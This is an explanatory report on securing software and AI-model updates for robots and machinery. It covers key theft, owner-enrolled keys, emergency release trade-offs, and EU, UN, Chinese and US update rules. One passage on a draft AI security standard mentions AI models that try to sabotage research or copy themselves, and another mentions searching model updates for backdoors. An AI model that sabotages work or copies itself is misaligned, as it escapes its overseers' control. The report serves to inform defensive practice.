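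The obvious weakness is theft of the secret keys. To limit the damage, the design also requires a lot of computation for each valid file. The researchers calculate that even a forger with 95% of the keys would need over 300 times as much computation as the legitimate server. This is a modest obstacle by the standards of cryptography, since if the server needed one second, a forger with similar computers would need about five minutes. In the researchers' own tests, the design cut devices' downtime by a factor of 5.9 compared with a package manager, which installs modules one by one.

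Owner-enrolled keys offer the most freedom. The owner adds her own public key to the machine, which then accepts software signed by either her or the maker. Many PCs already allow this. Secure boot still works, because the machine rejects code from anyone else, and the owner can keep repairing the machine after the maker has gone out of business.

Whoever can enrol a key can install any software signed with it, so a thief will try to enrol his own. Requiring someone to press a button inside the robot's case keeps out remote intruders but not a dishonest repair shop. An owner's key may also stay in the robot after she sells it. The robot should list its enrolled keys in its attestation reports, and a factory reset should remove them. An owner's key could be enough to change the navigation software, while changes to the safety controller's software would also need a signature from an engineer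 qualified to test it.

### When waiting is dangerous

Every approval takes time, and during an attack the delay does harm too. Suppose intruders are taking over two robots a day in a fleet of 1,000 through a security hole. They would take over 24 robots during a 12-day trial of the repair. Releasing the repair at once would avoid that loss, but it might disable the whole fleet. The expected loss is 10 robots if the chance of that is 1% and 30 if it is 3%, so the trial is the better choice when the chance is above 2.4%.

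Nobody knows these figures precisely in an emergency, and a hijacked robot may be far more dangerous than a disabled one. A one-day trial on 50 robots is often a sensible compromise. In this example, it would mean losing about two robots, but it would expose any fault that appears at start-up, as CrowdStrike's did.

The maker should decide in advance who may skip which step in an emergency. One engineer on night duty could be allowed to restore a version that others have already approved, while new code would still need a second person's approval. Restoring an old version is usually safer than writing a new one, but Knight Capital's losses grew when its staff restored old code without understanding the fault. The emergency route should also alert several people immediately and require a full review the next day, or staff will start using it to release ordinary changes quickly.

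An intruder will also look for a way to release software by declaring an emergency, and if that takes only one password, stealing it is enough. The unauthorised change to Grok went live in the middle of the night, when a second approver is hard to find, so a company that requires two approvers has to keep two on duty overnight.

Owners may not want to give up control over software changes, even in an emergency. Jeep restored the old software on its faulty hybrids without asking drivers to click anything, so the repair reached drivers who had never heard of the problem. But a maker that can do this can also install software the owner would have refused. The maker and owner can agree on terms at the time of sale. A hospital with delivery robots might accept emergency repairs at any hour, but only on robots that are at their chargers.

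## What do laws and standards require?

A robot's maker and owner can agree on who may install which software, but for many machines the law sets minimum requirements. Much of that law is new, and as of October 2026 some of the most relevant European rules have not yet taken effect. There is therefore little evidence yet of how inspectors and courts will apply them.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | What can follow a breach |
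|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers, importers and distributors of machinery, and businesses that substantially modify it | From 20 January 2027 | Withdrawal or recall, and national penalties |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and distributors of products containing software | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
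| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle makers in countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan | In force since January 2021 | Refusal or withdrawal of approval to sell the model |
| China's rules on vehicle updates | Carmakers selling in China | Technical standard since 1 January 2026 for new models | Refusal of approval, or a recall |
| US medical-device law | Makers of medical devices | Already in force | Seizure of devices, or a court order to stop selling them |

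### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers factory arms and warehouse robots but leaves cars, tractors and aircraft to other laws. Makers must identify the software and data that a machine's safety depends on and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. This data can include a speed limit or a file of model weights. The regulation does not prescribe signatures or secure boot, so makers have some freedom to decide what protection is adequate.

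The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of every change to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. For safety software loaded after the sale, the log must cover each version for five years after the upload. A factory reset could erase a log stored only inside a controller, as happened to the Siemens logs at the Polish heat plant, so makers would be wise to keep a copy elsewhere.

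The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on Machinery* (2023) requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. A recital, or explanatory paragraph, limits this duty to proportionate measures that protect safety, so the duty may not cover an attack that stops production without endangering anyone.

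Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software that performs a safety function in such a machine must record data on its safety decisions, and the maker must keep each record for a year. These rules partly address the problem that a learning machine can come to behave in ways its original approval did not cover.

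When the self-evolving part uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an outside testing organisation must take part in the assessment, whereas the maker can assess most other machinery alone. But Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation does not explicitly define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms, and warns that the term covers more than many technologists might assume. It could mean only machines that keep learning after the sale, or it could also include a network whose weights the maker froze after training.

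### When a change makes someone the manufacturer

A business that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for it, including a new safety assessment. A software change counts if it meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after the machine's sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
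- It requires either a new guard or protective device that involves modifying the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a warehouse raises its robot's speed limit from 1.5 to 3 m/s against the maker's instructions. The longer stopping distance increases the risk to people. If the robot now needs a longer-range scanner connected to its safety controller, the warehouse has probably made a substantial modification. A hobbyist who makes the same change to a robot for private use does not become its manufacturer.

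Under the last condition, many dangerous changes do not count as substantial. For example, a new control program could make a robot more likely to hit people, but if the right remedy is to reinstall the old program, no extra guard is needed and the change is not substantial. Other duties might still apply. A maker who has reason to believe that a machine does not comply with the regulation must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities immediately if it endangers people.

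### AI duties postponed to 2028

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. It was due to apply directly to AI that performs safety functions in machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains that an amending law changed this on 27 July 2026. The European Commission now has until 2 August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

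Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the wait a "two-year limbo". It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record to help the driver find out why. Makers may follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but the article argues that a standard cannot create protections missing from the law.

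EUROGIP replies that lawmakers intended to reorganise the duties and that the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements still apply in full. From January 2027, these include the record of safety decisions, kept for one year, which would help explain the forklift's failure if its AI counts as self-evolving. However, the regulation requires the record only so that a national authority can check whether the machine complies, and gives the driver no right to see it.

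### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most products with software and a data connection, including industrial robots, though cars and medical devices have their own rules. According to Hannes Snellman's *About the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) (Proposal)*, a law firm's summary, makers must offer security updates for at least five years. The act allows a shorter period for products with a shorter expected life. Makers must also distribute updates securely and, where technically feasible, separate security fixes from new functions, which lets a factory fix a security flaw without also changing how its robots move.

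Products must normally ship with secure settings switched on. This requirement would make it hard to sell a controller like the Hitachi units used in Poland, whose signature check was off by default.

A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. These duties also cover products sold before the act. They do not cover an ordinary programming mistake that makes a robot arm drop parts, because nobody has attacked the arm and its security is intact.

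A change needs a new assessment under this act if it affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. A patch that only reduces a security risk normally does neither.

### Vehicle updates

UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to prove that it has a reliable system for managing updates. An approval authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker must record which vehicles will receive it, confirm that it suits their hardware and software, and assess whether it affects anything the authority approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the maker must get the approval extended or obtain a new one. Other updates can go out under the existing approval.

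The vehicle must accept only authentic, unaltered updates. If a wireless installation fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. That requirement would not have prevented a fault like the Jeep's, which appeared after owners had installed the update.

China's technical standard, GB 44496-2024, is similar, but the government oversees individual updates more closely. A notice issued in February 2025 requires makers to file their updates with the industry ministry before releasing them. They need approval for changes to a vehicle's main technical characteristics and for new automated-driving functions, and they must not use an update to conceal a defect. The United States has no comparable approval step for cars. Makers certify their own vehicles and must report and repair safety defects afterwards.

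### Approving an AI model's changes in advance

A US medical device manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Repeated reviews would be slow for an AI model that improves with every batch of new data. In December 2022, Congress therefore wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

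The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a maker's plan for updates describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a program finds 900 of the 1,000 fractures in a set of X-rays. Its maker plans to retrain it on images from a new scanner, and promises to release a new version only if it finds at least 900 fractures in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. A version that finds 910 can go straight to hospitals if it also meets the other conditions, but one that finds 890 cannot. If the maker wants the program to look for tumours as well, that change is outside the plan and needs a new review.

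How well the plan protects patients depends on its tests. The new version, which finds 910 fractures, may still miss some that the old version found, perhaps mostly in children. A better protocol would limit the number of these misses and set separate targets for each group of patients.

Since March 2023, makers applying to sell internet-capable medical devices have had to give the FDA a plan for handling security flaws and a list of the device's software components. Routine security patches generally need no new FDA review.

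### Standards and a proposal

A standard is an agreed technical document that becomes binding only when a law or contract requires it. If the EU cites a standard in its *Official Journal*, a machine that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The maker can still choose another method and prove that it meets those requirements.

ISO 10218:2025 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including its tools and fences. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, is more specific about updates. It requires suppliers to test that a security update fixes the flaw and does not cause new problems. At its higher security levels, a device must check that an update is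 authentic before installing it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard that a non-profit task force released in March 2026. No law requires AI developers to follow it. It is meant to protect the most capable AI models from the best-resourced state attackers, with budgets of up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the models' weights in isolated areas where only tested and signed code could run, and two people would have to authorise critical operations. New training data from outside would wait in a separate area for automated screening and human review.

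The draft acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker. It also postpones measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves. A robot maker could adopt the draft's rule on tested and signed code, but the full standard, which includes shielded buildings and disconnected networks, would be excessive for a model used in a robot that picks up boxes.

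### One new grasping model, several answers

Suppose a maker sold 400 robot arms to European factories in 2025. Each arm picks up cardboard boxes behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when someone crosses it. In March 2027, the maker sends out a neural network with new, frozen weights that lets the arms grasp sharp-edged metal parts as well. A separate safety controller still limits each arm's speed and force.

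| Rule | Does the new model need a fresh assessment or approval? |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, if it is a substantial modification |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, because the main duties start in December 2027 |
| UN Regulation 156 and China's vehicle rules | No, because the arm is not a road vehicle |
| US medical-device law | No, but a surgical robot would need a review unless an approved plan covered the change |
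| ISO 10218 and IEC 62443 | No government approval, but the maker should reassess the risks and test the update |

Under the Machinery Regulation, the answer depends first on what "planned by the manufacturer" means. According to the recitals, the original risk assessment should cover software updates that the maker foresees when it sells the machine, which suggests that a plan made two years later does not count. But the definition gives no deadline. The maker did plan the new model in 2027, so on a literal reading, its own update could never be a substantial modification. A court may have to decide which reading applies.

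If the arm loses its grip on a piece of sharp metal during a fast movement, the piece could fly through the light curtain and hit someone. A plain fixed fence might not require any change to the safety control system, in which case the modification would not be substantial. If the factory instead installs a fence with a gate that stops the arm when it opens, someone has to connect the gate to the safety controller, and the modification probably is substantial. The factory's legal duties can therefore depend on how it protects people from the hazard.

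It may also be unclear who is responsible. Whoever "carries out" the modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. If the maker installs the model remotely, those duties fall to the maker. If the factory's engineers download the model, retrain it on their own parts and connect the new gate, the duties are more likely to fall to the factory.

The maker sold the arms under the older directive, so it did not have to build in the software logs that the new regulation requires. If an arm were substantially modified in March 2027, it would probably have to meet the new rules, and an arm without the memory for a five-year log might need new hardware. The maker therefore has a reason to say that it had planned the update.

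If the maker also used the new network to detect workers' hands, the network would perform a safety function. An outside organisation might then have to assess it, depending on whether frozen weights count as self-evolving. Keeping the safety function in the separate controller avoids that question and is also safer.

The regulation lets authorities request source code, which it defines as text that humans can understand. A model's weights do not fit that definition. A broader duty to provide whatever information is needed to prove compliance probably covers them, but an inspector would learn more from test results.

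None of these rules expressly requires the maker to search for a backdoor or to count the grasps that succeeded with the old model but fail with the new one, though a careful risk assessment should lead the maker to do both.

### Is anyone enforcing the rules?

No enforcement record can exist yet for the Machinery Regulation's software duties. EU governments have until 20 October 2026 to notify the Commission of their penalties, which may include criminal penalties for serious breaches. Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act began only a few weeks ago.

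Vehicle approval offers better evidence that such rules can affect what companies sell. In 2024, Porsche stopped selling the profitable petrol version of its Macan in the EU because the car did not meet UN Regulation 155, a companion rule on cybersecurity. This does not show that approved cars receive fewer faulty updates.

### Two objections

Critics argue that these laws regulate paperwork more than behaviour. A carmaker can have a certified update system, complete records and valid signatures, and still release software that makes cars brake for no reason. Defenders reply that lawmakers cannot list every bad behaviour in advance, and that good records help investigators find the cause of a failure. The criticism applies most to UN Regulation 156, which focuses on how makers manage updates, although other vehicle rules set requirements for brakes and steering. It applies less to the Machinery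 Regulation, which forbids robots from leaving their permitted space or ignoring a stop command, and to FDA plans that set a minimum performance for each new version.

Most of these laws exempt some security repairs from repeated approval. This addresses the other common objection, that repeated approval delays repairs while attackers are already using the flaw. The Machinery Regulation's recitals exclude repairs that do not affect compliance, the Cyber Resilience Act normally requires no new assessment for security patches, and the FDA allows routine patches without review. Approval still delays a repair when the maker combines it with a new function or when it changes how the machine moves.

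Approval rules can also discourage improvements. The European Union (2026) confirms in the recitals to its July amendments to the AI Act that high-risk systems already on the market can avoid the new duties while their design stays the same. After a significant design change, a system must meet the full requirements, including a new assessment. This spares makers from redesigning old products all at once, but it also gives companies a reason to leave outdated models in place. A plan for changes that is approved in advance reduces that incentive, because the maker knows before starting work which improvements it can release and which tests they must pass.
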